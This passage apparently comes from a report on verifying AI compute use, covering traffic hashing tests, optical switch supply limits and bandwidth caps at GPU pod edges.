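Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes an engineering company's tests of a working prototype for one part of the design. The company also gave Cankaya feedback. A server with a 32-core processor could hash a full 400-gigabit link if each packet held at least 1,500 bytes. It could not keep up with the smallest packets, which can arrive at 595 million a second. A cheaper network processor reached only 162 gigabits per second because it had to move each packet in and out of memory.

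The tests show that hashing at this speed is possible, but a server for every link would be impractical at a site with 10,000 links. Amodo thinks some verification plans will probably need dedicated chips. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that Amodo's tracker of progress across the field lists methods for assuring that taps are properly installed as "not on track".

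The supply of optical switches could delay a worldwide system for longer. Cankaya calculates that covering the equivalent of 100 million H100s, the number Epoch AI expects by 2027, would require about 390,600 switches. Manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023, and one forecast puts production at just over 50,000 in 2029. At the 2029 rate, making enough switches would take nearly eight years. Cankaya suggests starting at the boundary, adding storage taps within about a year, and extending the system to links between accelerators over several years.

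A verifier could cap the traffic instead of copying it, as Scher and Thiergart suggested. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes limiting average traffic at the edge of each pod over periods such as a minute. Suppose the cap were 1 gigabit per second, slightly more than Cankaya's 256 GPUs need to serve text. Sending one full set of gradients for a model with 6 trillion weights would then take about 27 hours. An operator could compress the gradients or exchange them less often, but training across pods would still be much harder.

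The cap would reveal almost nothing about the work, and it would not stop training within a pod. Lucid Computing's example pod has 72 GPUs with 13.5 terabytes of memory in total. At 16 bytes per weight, that is enough to train a model with up to about 840 billion weights, before allowing for intermediate results.
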